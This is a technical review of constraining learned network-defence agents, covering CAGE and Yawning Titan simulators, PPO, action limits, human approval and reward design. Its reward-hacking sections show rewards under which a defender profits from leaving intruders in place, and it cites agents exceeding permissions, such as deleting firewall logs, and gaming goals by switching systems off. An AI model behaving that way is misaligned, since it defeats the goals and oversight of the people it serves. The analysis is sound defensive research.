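# Constraining Learned Response Policies in Autonomous Network Defence: Action Limits, Human Feedback and Safe Exploration

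## What a learned network defender does and how it can cause harm

Autonomous network defence uses software to respond to intrusions in a computer network without a person choosing each step. Many security teams already run simple versions called playbooks, which are fixed rules that cut off or reimage a machine when a known attack signature appears. A learned defender instead follows a policy, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into probabilities over its possible actions. It learns this policy through reinforcement learning, by trying actions in many simulated attacks and shifting towards the ones that scored well.

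One reason to use a learned defender is speed. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) points out that an attacker can get from a first foothold to stolen data in minutes. Human analysts cannot keep that pace. Another reason is that a fixed rule covers only the attacks its author had in mind. But strong responses call for caution because they do harm even when there is no intruder. For example, reimaging a payroll server during a false alarm does much the same damage as an attacker switching it off.

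Researchers name the participants by colour. The blue agent defends, the red agent attacks, and green agents represent the ordinary users who need the network to work.

### Responding to an intrusion

Most research agents choose from a short list of responses. The list below comes from *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition run by TTCP, a defence research partnership. Times are in simulated steps.

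| Action | What it does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts about suspicious activity | automatic |
| Analyse | Examines one machine more closely for malware | 2 |
| Place a decoy | Starts a fake service that no user has reason to touch, so any contact with it points to an intruder | 2 |
| Remove | Stops the processes that monitoring flagged as malicious | 3 |
| Restore | Returns a machine to a clean image; nobody can work on it meanwhile | 5 |
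| Block traffic | Closes a connection between network zones, to users as well as intruders | 1 |

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules of an earlier challenge, in which Remove works only while the intruder has an ordinary user's rights. Once the intruder has root access, meaning full administrative control, only Restore works, so a defender that delays may have to use Restore even though it is more disruptive.

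Du and Kiekintveld trace an intrusion that shows why a defender can easily hesitate. Their network has eight machines: two public web servers, a time server and a database server on a private subnet, and an internal web server with three workstations. The defender checks the network every five seconds. The intruder first exploits a flaw in a WordPress backup tool on one of the public servers. This raises a single alert, which looks like the alerts for other malformed requests that morning.

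From there the intruder scans the private subnet and guesses a weak password on the time server. At about the same time, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks identical to the intruder's, and a backup job opens a remote session on the time server. The intruder then finds a script that the time server runs on a schedule with root rights, rewrites it and waits for it to run. With root access, the intruder collects stored database credentials, moves to the database server and copies out its tables, while the internal web server keeps sending legitimate queries to the same database.

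Isolating the public web server after that first alert would have ended the attack but disconnected everyone using the site, and the alert alone did not justify that. A decoy on the time server might have caught the intruder later, but only if the intruder tolerated suspicious signs; a more cautious attacker would have recognised the decoy and withdrawn. The defender never directly observes that the intruder controls a machine. It sees only small rises in alert counts, each of which could have an innocent explanation.

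### The decision problem

Researchers formalise this situation as a Markov decision process, which *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) writes as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the network can be in and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ is the set of possible rewards, the numbers that score each step, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the network got there.

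A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

In practice the sum usually stops at the end of an episode, one simulated run after which the network resets.

A defender never sees the full state, so a partially observable Markov decision process is the better model. It adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and a function $O(o \mid s, a)$, the probability of seeing observation $o$ when the true state is $s$ and the agent has taken action $a$. A healthy machine and a hijacked one can produce the same observation, so the agent has to act on how likely each case is.

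The discount factor $\gamma$ and the penalty for restoring a server determine how likely an intrusion must be before restoring is the better choice. Suppose an intruder controls a server with probability $p$. Restoring the server loses 1 point immediately and certainly evicts the intruder. Leaving it alone loses 1 point a step for ten steps if the intruder is there, and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted ten-step loss is $1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^9 \approx 6.5$, so restoring is better whenever $p$ exceeds $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.5$, later losses count for so little that the total is about 2, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.9 but restoring loses 5 points, the threshold is 77 per cent.

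At the 15 per cent threshold, roughly 85 of every 100 borderline Restores hit a healthy server. This is still the optimal policy given the reward values the designers chose. Much of the harm a learned defender does can come from those values rather than from a failure to learn.

When several agents defend one network and all receive the same reward, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, recommend this model for defenders whose objectives align perfectly. Each agent acts on its own partial view and doesn't need to know what the others have just seen.

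### How PPO changes a policy

The most common learning algorithm in this work is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It uses two learned components, which *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes as an actor that selects actions and a critic that evaluates them. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return from a given situation.

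In each round of training, the current policy defends the simulated network for a batch of steps while the program records its observations, actions and rewards. For each action, the program then computes an advantage $A$, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average choice in that situation. It then adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

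One lucky batch could push the policy a long way in a bad direction, and PPO guards against this by clipping. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Say the policy restores a certain server 10 per cent of the time and the batch makes Restore look good. The objective improves as that probability rises to 12 per cent and then goes flat, so this batch gives no reason to go further. Had Restore looked bad, the incentive would have run out at 8 per cent.

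Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update, but it is not a safety limit, because Restore can still go from rare to constant over hundreds of updates. PPO also learns an action's consequences only from taking it, so a policy in training must restore some healthy servers before it can learn that doing so is harmful.

The trained policy still chooses its actions by random draw, so two runs of the same agent on the same network can go very differently. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran one published defender repeatedly on the same set of simulated scenarios. They attributed 88.9 per cent of the variation in its results per episode to these draws and what followed from them.

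### Three test environments

Agents cannot practise on live intrusions in a working network, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, three of which recur in the literature.

Yawning Titan is the most abstract. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, introduced it as a UK government simulator in which the network is a graph. Each node has a vulnerability score, a flag for whether the defender has isolated it, and a flag for whether the attacker holds it. A separate flag records whether the defender knows about the intrusion. The blue agent can scan, lower a node's vulnerability, evict the attacker, reset a node, add decoys, and isolate or reconnect nodes. An attacker of skill $RS$ takes a node with vulnerability $v$ if the score

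$$AS = \frac{100 \times RS^2}{RS + (1 - v)}$$

is at least as high as a random number between 0 and 100. An attacker of skill 0.5 therefore succeeds a quarter of the time against a node of vulnerability 0.5, and half the time when the vulnerability is 1.

Andrew and colleagues deliberately left out operating systems, hardware, user accounts and passwords to keep experiments quick. Their model has one attacker, one defender and no users, so disruption exists only as a penalty that the experimenter assigns to an action. The attacker moves first, then the defender, and the simulator issues a reward only after both have moved. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, noticed that an attacker can so seize a node and lose it again within a single step, leaving no trace in the reward or the observation.

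CAGE 2, the second in the TTCP series, simulates a factory network on a platform called CybORG. The network has 13 hosts in three subnets. The user subnet has five machines, the enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet has three hosts and the server that keeps the factory running. The attacker starts on one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine. To succeed, it must discover other machines and their services, exploit one of those services, escalate to root and disrupt the operational server. One scripted attacker, B-line, knows the layout and takes the shortest route. Another, Meander, works through each subnet in turn. A third does nothing, to check that the defender can recognise when there is no attack.

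The blue agent receives 52 bits, four per host, and picks one of 145 actions. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) calculates the number of actions as $2 + (13 \times 11)$, because Sleep and Monitor need no target and the other eleven commands, eight of them decoys, apply to any of the 13 hosts. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review, reports that monitoring misses 5 in 100 infections, whereas Analyse always finds an infection.

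CAGE 2 has no action for isolating a machine or blocking traffic, and its score counts the intruder's access and each use of Restore but not the work users lose. *CybORG++* (2024) also lists faults in the original code: the simulator mislabels some decoys, some exploits don't trigger the penalty they should, and some intrusions never appear in the defender's observations. Bates and colleagues therefore used MiniCAGE, a corrected and faster version. Anyone comparing two CAGE 2 results needs to know which code produced them.

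CAGE 4 comes closest to modelling the conflict between security and service. Five blue agents defend a military base's network for 500 steps. One covers the three headquarters zones, and the other four cover one zone each. Each time it runs, the simulator gives each zone a random number of machines, with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines. The agents can communicate only through 8-bit messages, and not all of them can do so. No agent defends the contractor network, where the attacker always keeps a foothold.

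Green agents act as users on every host. They work locally or call services elsewhere, occasionally set off false alerts, and now and then open a phishing email that lets an attacker in. The blue team loses points whenever green agents cannot work, and the penalty for the same response to the same alert depends on the phase of the mission. If a green agent tries twice to work on an operational machine during the five steps of a Restore, the team loses 2 points in the planning phase and 20 when that zone's mission is active.

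Actions in CAGE 4 take time. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards any action sent to an agent that is still busy with the previous one, and deducts a point for a discarded Restore as though it had run. A count of the actions an agent ordered can therefore include some that never ran. The observation space documented by TTCP does not include the flag that marks an agent as busy.

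The attacker follows a fixed table of probabilities and does not learn from the defence. Rice and colleagues changed most of that table so that the attacker escalated faster and spent more of its time on disruption, and the two leading defenders' losses grew about sixfold. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 practitioners, object to turn-taking in such simulators because real attackers, users and defenders act at the same time. They also object to "magic" observations that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a flag that reveals whether a host is compromised. An agent that relies on such a flag loses it when it is deployed, which is one part of the simulation-to-reality gap.

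### How mature the field is

Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. This fits an earlier forecast by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute. The two institutions looked at the field when the CAGE competitions were new and judged that operational use was years away. Among other things, they wanted operators to be able to redirect or stop the system, and they wanted logs from which someone could reconstruct its decisions.

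Work outside pure simulation has since increased. In a 2024 white paper on UK defence research, the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash reported that learned agents had defended a "real" network against a "real" attack (the quotation marks are the paper's). Hicks and colleagues mention some success in moving an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware, which took significant engineering effort.

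The most informative trial is *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026). Agents trained in simulation defended 37 virtual machines, with simulated users at work, against two hours of automated attack. The agents could power off a machine or cut its traffic to other subnets. They did better overall than a hand-written rule, but five people with experience of log analysis kept total costs lowest, mainly because they handled false alarms better. The trial had only five human participants and one network, but its conditions were realistic by the standards of the field, and Nyberg and colleagues conclude that much work remains before practical use.

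Some researchers now use a language model as the defender instead of a policy trained for the task. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) tries this in CAGE 4. A language model already has general knowledge of security and does not need millions of practice steps, but its actions can take machines offline just as a trained policy's can.

### Four kinds of harm

A defender's own actions can damage the network. The hand-written rule in the Nyberg trial stopped the attacker but greatly reduced availability because it acted on every alert. Learned agents can cause even more disruption. Andrew and colleagues warn that unless disruption is penalised, disconnecting every node from the network is a trivial solution.

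The opposite failure is a missed attack, in which the defender waits, or responds too weakly or too late, and the intruder does the damage. In CAGE 4, an attacker who has just broken into a machine needs two steps to gain root access. A defender that analyses the machine before trying to remove the intruder needs five, so the intruder may have had full control for three steps before the response finishes. Almost any restriction on disruptive responses makes missed attacks more likely, and an agent can satisfy even the strictest limit on disruption by doing nothing.

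While an agent is learning, its mistakes harm whoever owns the machines it practises on. Bates and colleagues trained their CAGE agents for 2.5 million steps. At one step every five seconds, the interval in Du and Kiekintveld's testbed, that would take almost 145 days of continuous trial and error, and users would lose their sessions whenever the agent isolated or rebooted a machine by mistake. Du and Kiekintveld cut training to three days by having the agent train mostly inside a learned model of the network, but they still used an emulated network with artificial users rather than a production one.

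An attacker can also provoke the defender into doing the damage. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe intruders who disturb monitoring data so that automated defences overreact or mistake benign behaviour for malicious. An attacker who can make a healthy database server look infected can get the defender to take it offline without breaking into it. The result looks like an ordinary false alarm, but the attacker chooses the target and how often it happens. A false-alarm rate measured with innocent users therefore gives little assurance against such attacks. Most experiments omit this problem, and Du and Kiekintveld explicitly exclude attacks on the defender's learned components.

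### Kinds of limit

Builders can limit an agent at several points. They can penalise disruption in the reward, so that training steers the policy away from it. An action mask sets the probability of forbidden or impossible actions to zero before the agent chooses. An operating budget caps the disruption in one episode, for instance by allowing a set number of Restores. Its formal counterpart is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping expected harms, such as disruption, below fixed limits. A shield is a separate component that checks each proposed action against a rule and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Safe exploration keeps harm within limits while the agent is learning, often by training it in a simulator or a copy of the network. Human feedback adds people's judgements of good and bad responses to the training. Once the agent is running,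 operators can approve or veto its actions, or use policy shaping, which changes its action probabilities without retraining.

Each of these reduces some harms and can worsen others. For example, if a mask forbids the agent from restoring the database server, no attacker can trick it into doing so, but an intruder who gains root access there will stay until a person steps in.

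## Deciding what the agent may do and which harms to limit

An engineer who sets the agent's reward or action mask is also deciding how many healthy servers the organisation will take offline to catch one intruder. The people responsible for the business need to make that decision before training starts.

### Writing the specification

Hicks and colleagues recommend writing a specification before making any choices about the simulator or the reward. It describes the network, the assets to protect, the services the business depends on, the assumed attacker, the defender's powers and limits, and the criteria for success. They also advise recording uncertainties, such as how the network may change and how often the defender will mistake harmless software for malware. Builders can then train the agent on a smaller version of the problem and add realism in stages.

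An example firm has 40 staff, each with a laptop. It has one file server, one login server that checks everyone's password, and one administrator, who works from 08:00 to 18:00. The figures here and below are invented. A "user-hour" means one person unable to work for one hour.

| Part of the specification | The firm's answer |
|---|---|
| Assets | The shared files and the password database |
| Services that must stay up | Logins and file access, 08:00 to 18:00 on working days |
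| Attacker | Enters through a phishing email on one laptop and needs 30 minutes to reach the file server and encrypt it; can also trigger false alerts on other machines |
| Authority | The firm's own laptops and servers, but not staff phones, the email provider's systems or any outside machine |
| Success | The file server escapes encryption in at least 90 per cent of test intrusions, and the agent's mistakes cost staff no more than 10 user-hours a month |

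How quickly the defender must act depends on the assumed attacker. A defender with thirty minutes has time for a phone call during the day but cannot wait until the next morning for a decision. Some intruders stay hidden for months before they act. Hicks and colleagues warn that training in short, fixed episodes biases an agent towards short-term gains, so a firm worried about such intruders would need a different training set-up as well as a different specification.

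### Setting the limits of authority

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) sets out requirements for such agents. It is a joint report that CSET and the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published in separate US and UK editions. CSET's edition describes an agent that can make high-stakes decisions without prior approval, but only within authorised bounds and inside the organisation's own network. It rules out offensive action beyond that network. The firm's agent could therefore block traffic to a server that an intruder is using, but could not break into that server.

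Lohn and colleagues pointed out that it may be hard to say who is legally responsible when an agent overreacts or an attacker deceives it. They saw no need for immediate regulation, since existing security products and contractors raise similar questions. The firm still needs to name someone who answers for the agent's mistakes.

A written boundary does little to restrain an agent whose account has the technical rights to cross it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five agencies from allied countries, gives the example of a company that lets an update agent write to any part of its file systems. An insider asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it.

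That guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models, which take written requests. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can choose only from its list of actions, but the software that carries out those actions may have much broader permissions, and an intruder who takes over the software gains all of those permissions. The firm should therefore allow the agent's account to isolate laptops but not to delete backups. ASD's ACSC also recommends checking permissions at each request instead of once at start-up, and preventing agents from writing to logs.

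### Sorting actions by consequence

Lohn and colleagues suggest matching an agent's autonomy to the complexity of each action and the impact of an error. ASD's ACSC recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The firm can apply this advice by asking whether anyone can reverse each action, how many people it affects, and how long it takes to undo. Multiplying the last two answers gives the harm from a mistake in user-hours.

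The firm lets the agent act alone when an action is fully reversible and a mistake would lose no more than one user-hour. Actions that could lose more time, and those that destroy recent work, need the administrator's approval. The firm prohibits any action that destroys evidence or backups, goes beyond the agent's authority, or removes the means of reversing other actions.

| Action | Reversible? | Users affected | Time to undo | Cost of a mistake | Class |
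|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a machine | Nothing to reverse | 0 | None | None | Full autonomy |
| Isolate one laptop | Yes | 1 | 30 minutes | 0.5 user-hours | Full autonomy |
| Reimage one laptop | No, work saved only on the laptop is lost | 1 | 3 hours | 3 user-hours and the lost work | Human approval |
| Isolate the file server | Yes | 40 | 30 minutes | 20 user-hours | Human approval |
| Restore the file server from last night's backup | No, the day's edits are lost | 40 | 4 hours | 160 user-hours and the lost edits | Human approval |
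| Shut down the login server | Yes, but only from its own keyboard | 40 | 2 hours | 80 user-hours | Prohibited |
| Delete logs or backups | No | 40 | Never | No upper limit | Prohibited |

The firm prohibits the agent from shutting down the login server, even though doing so costs less than restoring the file server. The administrator has to log in to reverse anything else the agent has done, and nobody can log in while that server is down.

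The time to undo a mistake includes the time before someone notices it. In the table, an employee takes 20 minutes to report a dead connection and the administrator takes 10 minutes to restore it. But if the agent isolates a laptop on Friday evening, nobody will reconnect it until Monday, and an employee who planned to work on it for eight hours on Saturday will lose those eight hours.

Small actions also add up. If the agent isolates all 40 laptops one after another, the disruption totals 20 user-hours, the same as isolating the file server, which needs approval. The firm could let the agent keep at most two laptops isolated at once without asking, a simple form of operating budget. An attacker who triggers false alerts could then provoke only two isolations at a time.

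Approval also takes time. Lohn and colleagues note that an agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for a person at every step. They add that people are sometimes fast enough, because large file transfers take time and some attackers move slowly to avoid detection. In the firm, the administrator answers within 10 minutes during the day. At night nobody answers until 08:00, so any action that requires approval is in effect prohibited until then.

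The firm might therefore let the agent isolate the file server by itself overnight. If the agent is wrong, the administrator reconnects the server by 08:10, and 40 people lose 10 minutes each, or about 7 user-hours. That exceeds the one-hour limit for acting alone, but encryption that stopped everyone's work for three eight-hour days would waste 960 user-hours. Two such false alarms in a month would still break the firm's 10-hour limit, so the firm would have to raise that limit or have someone check the server before work starts.

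Lohn and colleagues leave open whether an agent should gain more autonomy in exceptional circumstances, and suggest that authorisation could vary with the threat, as military alert levels do. But an attacker may be able to fake the conditions that trigger a change in authorisation. Changes made at set times are harder to manipulate than changes triggered by alerts.

### What the policy reports ask for

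Lohn and colleagues based their requirements on interviews with 23 experts in government, industry, academia and law. The requirements include auditability, which means keeping logs of an agent's decisions and its reasons for them, and directability, which means being able to redirect or stop the agent. They also include observability, which means that operators can see what is happening on the network and how well the agent is performing.

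For auditability, the firm would need to record the alerts the agent received, the probability it gave each action, the action it took and any approval. For directability, the firm would need a way to cut off the agent's account even when the login server is down. For observability, the firm could give the administrator a screen listing every isolated machine and how long it has been offline.

The report also recommends that agents adapt to new threats, resist theft and tampering, and work in networks that differ from the one they trained in. All of this reflects expert opinion from 2023. CSET's edition is based on the same interviews, so it does not provide independent support.

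Hicks and colleagues focus more on how builders can tell whether an agent meets its specification. They want evaluators to measure events on the network directly, such as which machines are attacked and where the agent intervenes, because the average reward shows only how well the agent maximised that reward. They also want training environments that make it easy to add or remove limits on actions. A firm could then train agents with and without permission to isolate the file server and compare the results.

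### Official guidance on automated action

Government agencies already advise on playbooks. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) covers the software that collects security logs (SIEM) and the software that runs playbooks (SOAR). It warns that a badly configured system may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the source and disrupt services. It also recommends involving legal or compliance experts when deciding what to automate.

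ASD's ACSC considers automated response usually unsuitable for organisations without an established log-monitoring system or an experienced security team. It would probably not suit the example firm, which has a single administrator. Before deploying log monitoring, a security team needs to learn what normal activity looks like, which takes at least several weeks. If an intruder is already present during that time, the team may mistake the intruder's activity for normal activity. In its version for executives, ASD's ACSC (2025) adds that automated actions complement human responders and do not replace them.

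The 2026 guidance on AI agents is stricter. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say a human should approve any high-impact action, and that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They list system resets among the actions that need a human checkpoint. Taken literally, this would include Restore, which agents in the CAGE simulators use without approval. An agent trained in CAGE 2 would have to wait for a person before evicting an intruder with root access, and its training would not have prepared it for the delay.

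Operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as water treatment, calls for more caution because a wrong action can injure people. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. One reason is that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

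CISA also asks for a way to fall back to manual control or conventional automation, and for thresholds that trigger the switch, for example when the AI's performance drops too low. Logs should show which actions the AI took. The guidance is voluntary, and operators choose the thresholds.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology puts more weight on the benefits in its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft lists automated lock-down among the opportunities for AI in incident response and advises organisations to keep checking whether the technology is mature enough for their needs.

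### How a specification fails

Some requirements sound clear but can't be measured as written. Hicks and colleagues give "user data must have high availability" as an example of a business requirement, but nobody can test it until someone defines what counts as available, for whom and when. Even a number may not be enough, because 99 per cent availability over a 30-day month allows 7.2 hours of downtime, all of which could fall on payday. The firm's limit in user-hours is better, but builders can test it only in a simulator that models users at work, which CAGE 2 does not.

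The agent's decisions are similarly hard to audit. A log can record a neural network's inputs and the probabilities it produced, but an auditor cannot tell from these why it chose an action. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. A firm that requires reasons for the agent's actions should therefore specify what evidence it would accept.

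Limits copied from a simulator can fail on a real network. Suppose a builder allows five Restores in each 500-step episode. If a step lasts five seconds, as in Du and Kiekintveld's testbed, an episode lasts about 42 minutes, and the cap allows about 173 Restores a day. That would hardly limit the agent, because the firm has only 42 machines and restoring its file server takes four hours. A real network also has no episodes, so the builder must decide when the allowance renews.

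Copying a simulator's list of actions can also cause problems. A specification based on CAGE 2 would leave out isolation, one of the firm's least disruptive reversible responses. Hicks and colleagues also warn that a reward can treat restoring one user's machine as equivalent to restoring an operational server. In the firm, restoring the user's machine by mistake loses 3 user-hours, while restoring the server by mistake loses 160.

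A useless policy may also satisfy the stated goal. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent told to "keep malware off of all systems", which could succeed by switching every system off. ASD's ACSC describes the reverse case, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. The firm guards against both by limiting disruption as well as successful attacks, but a policy that does nothing can still pass if the test attacker is too weak. For example, if the attacker encrypts the file server in only 8 per cent of runs with no defender present, a do-nothing policy leaves the server unencrypted in 92 per cent of runs and causes no lost user-hours.

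An agent could also pass by asking the administrator about every alert, which leaves all the work to a person. To catch such cases before training, the firm can score three simple policies against its criteria: do nothing, isolate everything and always ask. If any of them passes, the criteria need tightening. For example, the firm could require the agent to stop three-quarters of the attacks that succeed against the do-nothing policy, and limit how many requests it may send the administrator each day.

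## Designing the reward

To train an agent, a builder has to reduce the specification to one number per step. Combining all the harms into that number determines how much each one counts relative to every other, including pairs that nobody thought to compare.

### The CAGE 2 reward

Many published defenders learned from the reward in CAGE 2. Kiely and colleagues, who created the challenge, define it at each step as

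$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - r - 10\,i$$

Here $h$ is the number of ordinary machines on which the intruder has root access, and $s$ is the number of servers. The value of $r$ is 1 if the defender uses Restore, and $i$ is 1 if the intruder disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from $h$ because the defender can never clear the intruder's first machine. According to Foley and colleagues, this permanent foothold is there to prevent trivial defences. Without it, a defender could presumably win by restoring that machine on the first step.

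The best possible score is 0. If the intruder holds one extra user machine for 20 steps and a server for 3 steps, and the defender then restores the server, the defender loses 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points. One disruption of the operational server would add another 10 to the loss. In the competition, the leading entries lost about 11 to 14 points over 100 steps against B-line, the attacker that knows the network. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the organisers' hand-written rule, built around Restore, lost 184.

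A Restore deducts 1 point from the defender's reward, and an intruder on a user machine deducts 0.1 points per step. Restoring the machine is therefore worthwhile only if the intruder would otherwise have stayed for more than 10 steps. For a server, the threshold is one step. Discounting future losses with $\gamma = 0.99$ raises the threshold for a user machine to 11 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all future losses on a user machine total at most 1 point, so restoring it is never worthwhile. Episodes also end, unlike the operation of a real network, so restoring a user machine in the last few steps is never worthwhile either.

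These sums assume that the intruder stays away after a Restore. If it instead gets back in after three steps, restoring a user machine saves 0.3 points and restoring a server saves 3, while each Restore carries a penalty of 1 point. An agent that follows these incentives leaves user machines infected and restores servers over and over.

Bates and colleagues found this pattern in agents they trained on the standard reward. In each 100-step episode, the agents restored enterprise machines 57 times and the operational server 12 times, but user machines only 16 times. The intruder has to pass through the user machines to reach the servers, so clearing them is worth more than avoiding the 0.1-point penalty. An agent can learn this from the losses that follow many steps later, but that is much harder than learning from an immediate penalty.

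Bates and colleagues question the relative sizes of other penalties. The defender loses 1 point a step for an intruder on the operational server, the same as for one on any enterprise server, even though the intruder is one action away from a disruption that loses 10 points. An intruder on any of the three other machines in the operational subnet loses the defender 0.1 points a step, the same as one on a user's machine, although those three machines are much closer to the target. Anyone who changes the network's layout has to work out the values again.

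The reward does not penalise the defender while the intruder has only an ordinary user's rights, or for analysing machines, removing malware or placing decoys. Kiely and colleagues found that two of the three best entries relied heavily on decoys, while the other mostly analysed machines and removed the intruder early. Their scores were close, so a firm for which decoys are expensive to maintain could not have chosen between them on score alone.

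CAGE 2 also gives the same penalty for a Restore however long the machine is down. Cyberwheel, another simulator, gives each action an immediate reward and a recurring one. A builder could use the recurring reward to penalise the defender at every step until an isolated laptop is reconnected. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite Cyberwheel's expert-written reward values so that the defender would act more proactively. The attacker followed the same script throughout. Only the defender's reward for the attacker's actions changed, and a higher reward could lead the defender to place more decoys.

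### When the Restore charge dominates the score

CAGE 4 mainly penalises work that users lose, but its simulator also deducts 1 point for every Restore. Rice and colleagues found that the challenge's published reward tables omit this penalty. It makes up 41.4 per cent of the total loss for KEEP, one of the two leading defenders with public code, which uses Restore nearly 80 times an episode. The other defender, H-MARL Expert, scores about 51 points better than KEEP. The Restore penalty accounts for 40 of those points, so most of the gap reflects how often each defender uses Restore rather than how well it stops intruders.

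The penalty for Restore can change the score without changing the defence. Both defenders check whether an agent is still busy before giving it another action. Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL, so the defender sent extra Restores, which the simulator discarded but still penalised. This more than doubled the loss, adding 146 points an episode, although the simulator carried out the same actions at every step.

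### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. Hicks and colleagues attribute it to rewards that are misaligned with the goal of the defence.

A reward published with Yawning Titan shows how this could happen. Bates and colleagues reproduce its main terms. The defender gains 0.5 points for each step in which it does nothing and loses 1 point for restoring a node. The defender loses points for compromised nodes only when the attacker holds more than 30 per cent of all nodes.

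In a network of ten nodes, suppose an intruder takes three, finds the payroll database on one of them and stops spreading. The intruder holds exactly 30 per cent of the nodes, so there is no penalty. A defender that does nothing for 100 steps gains 50 points. A defender that restores all three nodes first loses 3 points and then gains 0.5 in each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 45.5. With these terms alone, the best policy is to let the intruder copy the payroll data. The full reward has other terms that could change the totals, but the threshold and the bonus for inaction both encourage the defender to leave the intruder in place.

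Agents don't always exploit a reward in the ways builders expect. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) added a bonus to CAGE 2 for each step without a penalty. An agent might have learned to avoid looking for intruders, but they saw no sign of this. CAGE 2 calculates its penalties from the true state of the network, so an agent gains nothing by failing to notice an intrusion. If a builder calculated the reward from alerts instead, an agent could increase its reward by failing to detect intrusions.

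### Shaping theory

Training is slow when rewards are rare, so designers often add smaller rewards as hints along the way. This is called reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which hints are safe. Their theorem uses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that rates how good each state is. When the network moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

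to the ordinary reward. Any policy that was optimal before the change is still optimal afterwards, and the change creates no new optimal policies. The theorem also has a converse. If a designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, this is the only form of hint that is guaranteed to be safe. For any other form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best.

The proof rests on a sum that cancels. Over a run, the discounted hints add up to

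$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The last term approaches zero in a very long run, but in a fixed-length episode the designer has to set the final potential to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so the hints change the return of every policy by the same amount.

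Suppose a designer breaks the rule with a hint that adds 2 points to the CAGE 2 reward every time the agent evicts an intruder from a user machine. An agent that keeps the intruder out with a decoy scores 0, while one that lets the intruder in for a step loses 0.1, loses 1 more for using Restore and then gains the 2-point bonus, for a net gain of 0.9. It can repeat this each time the intruder returns, so the best policy is now to let intruders in.

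A potential of −2 for each user machine the intruder holds removes the profit from losing a machine and winning it back. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loses 1.8 points when the intruder takes a machine. Winning it back one step later gains 2 points, which discounting reduces to 1.8, so the two cancel. The agent still gets immediate feedback on both events.

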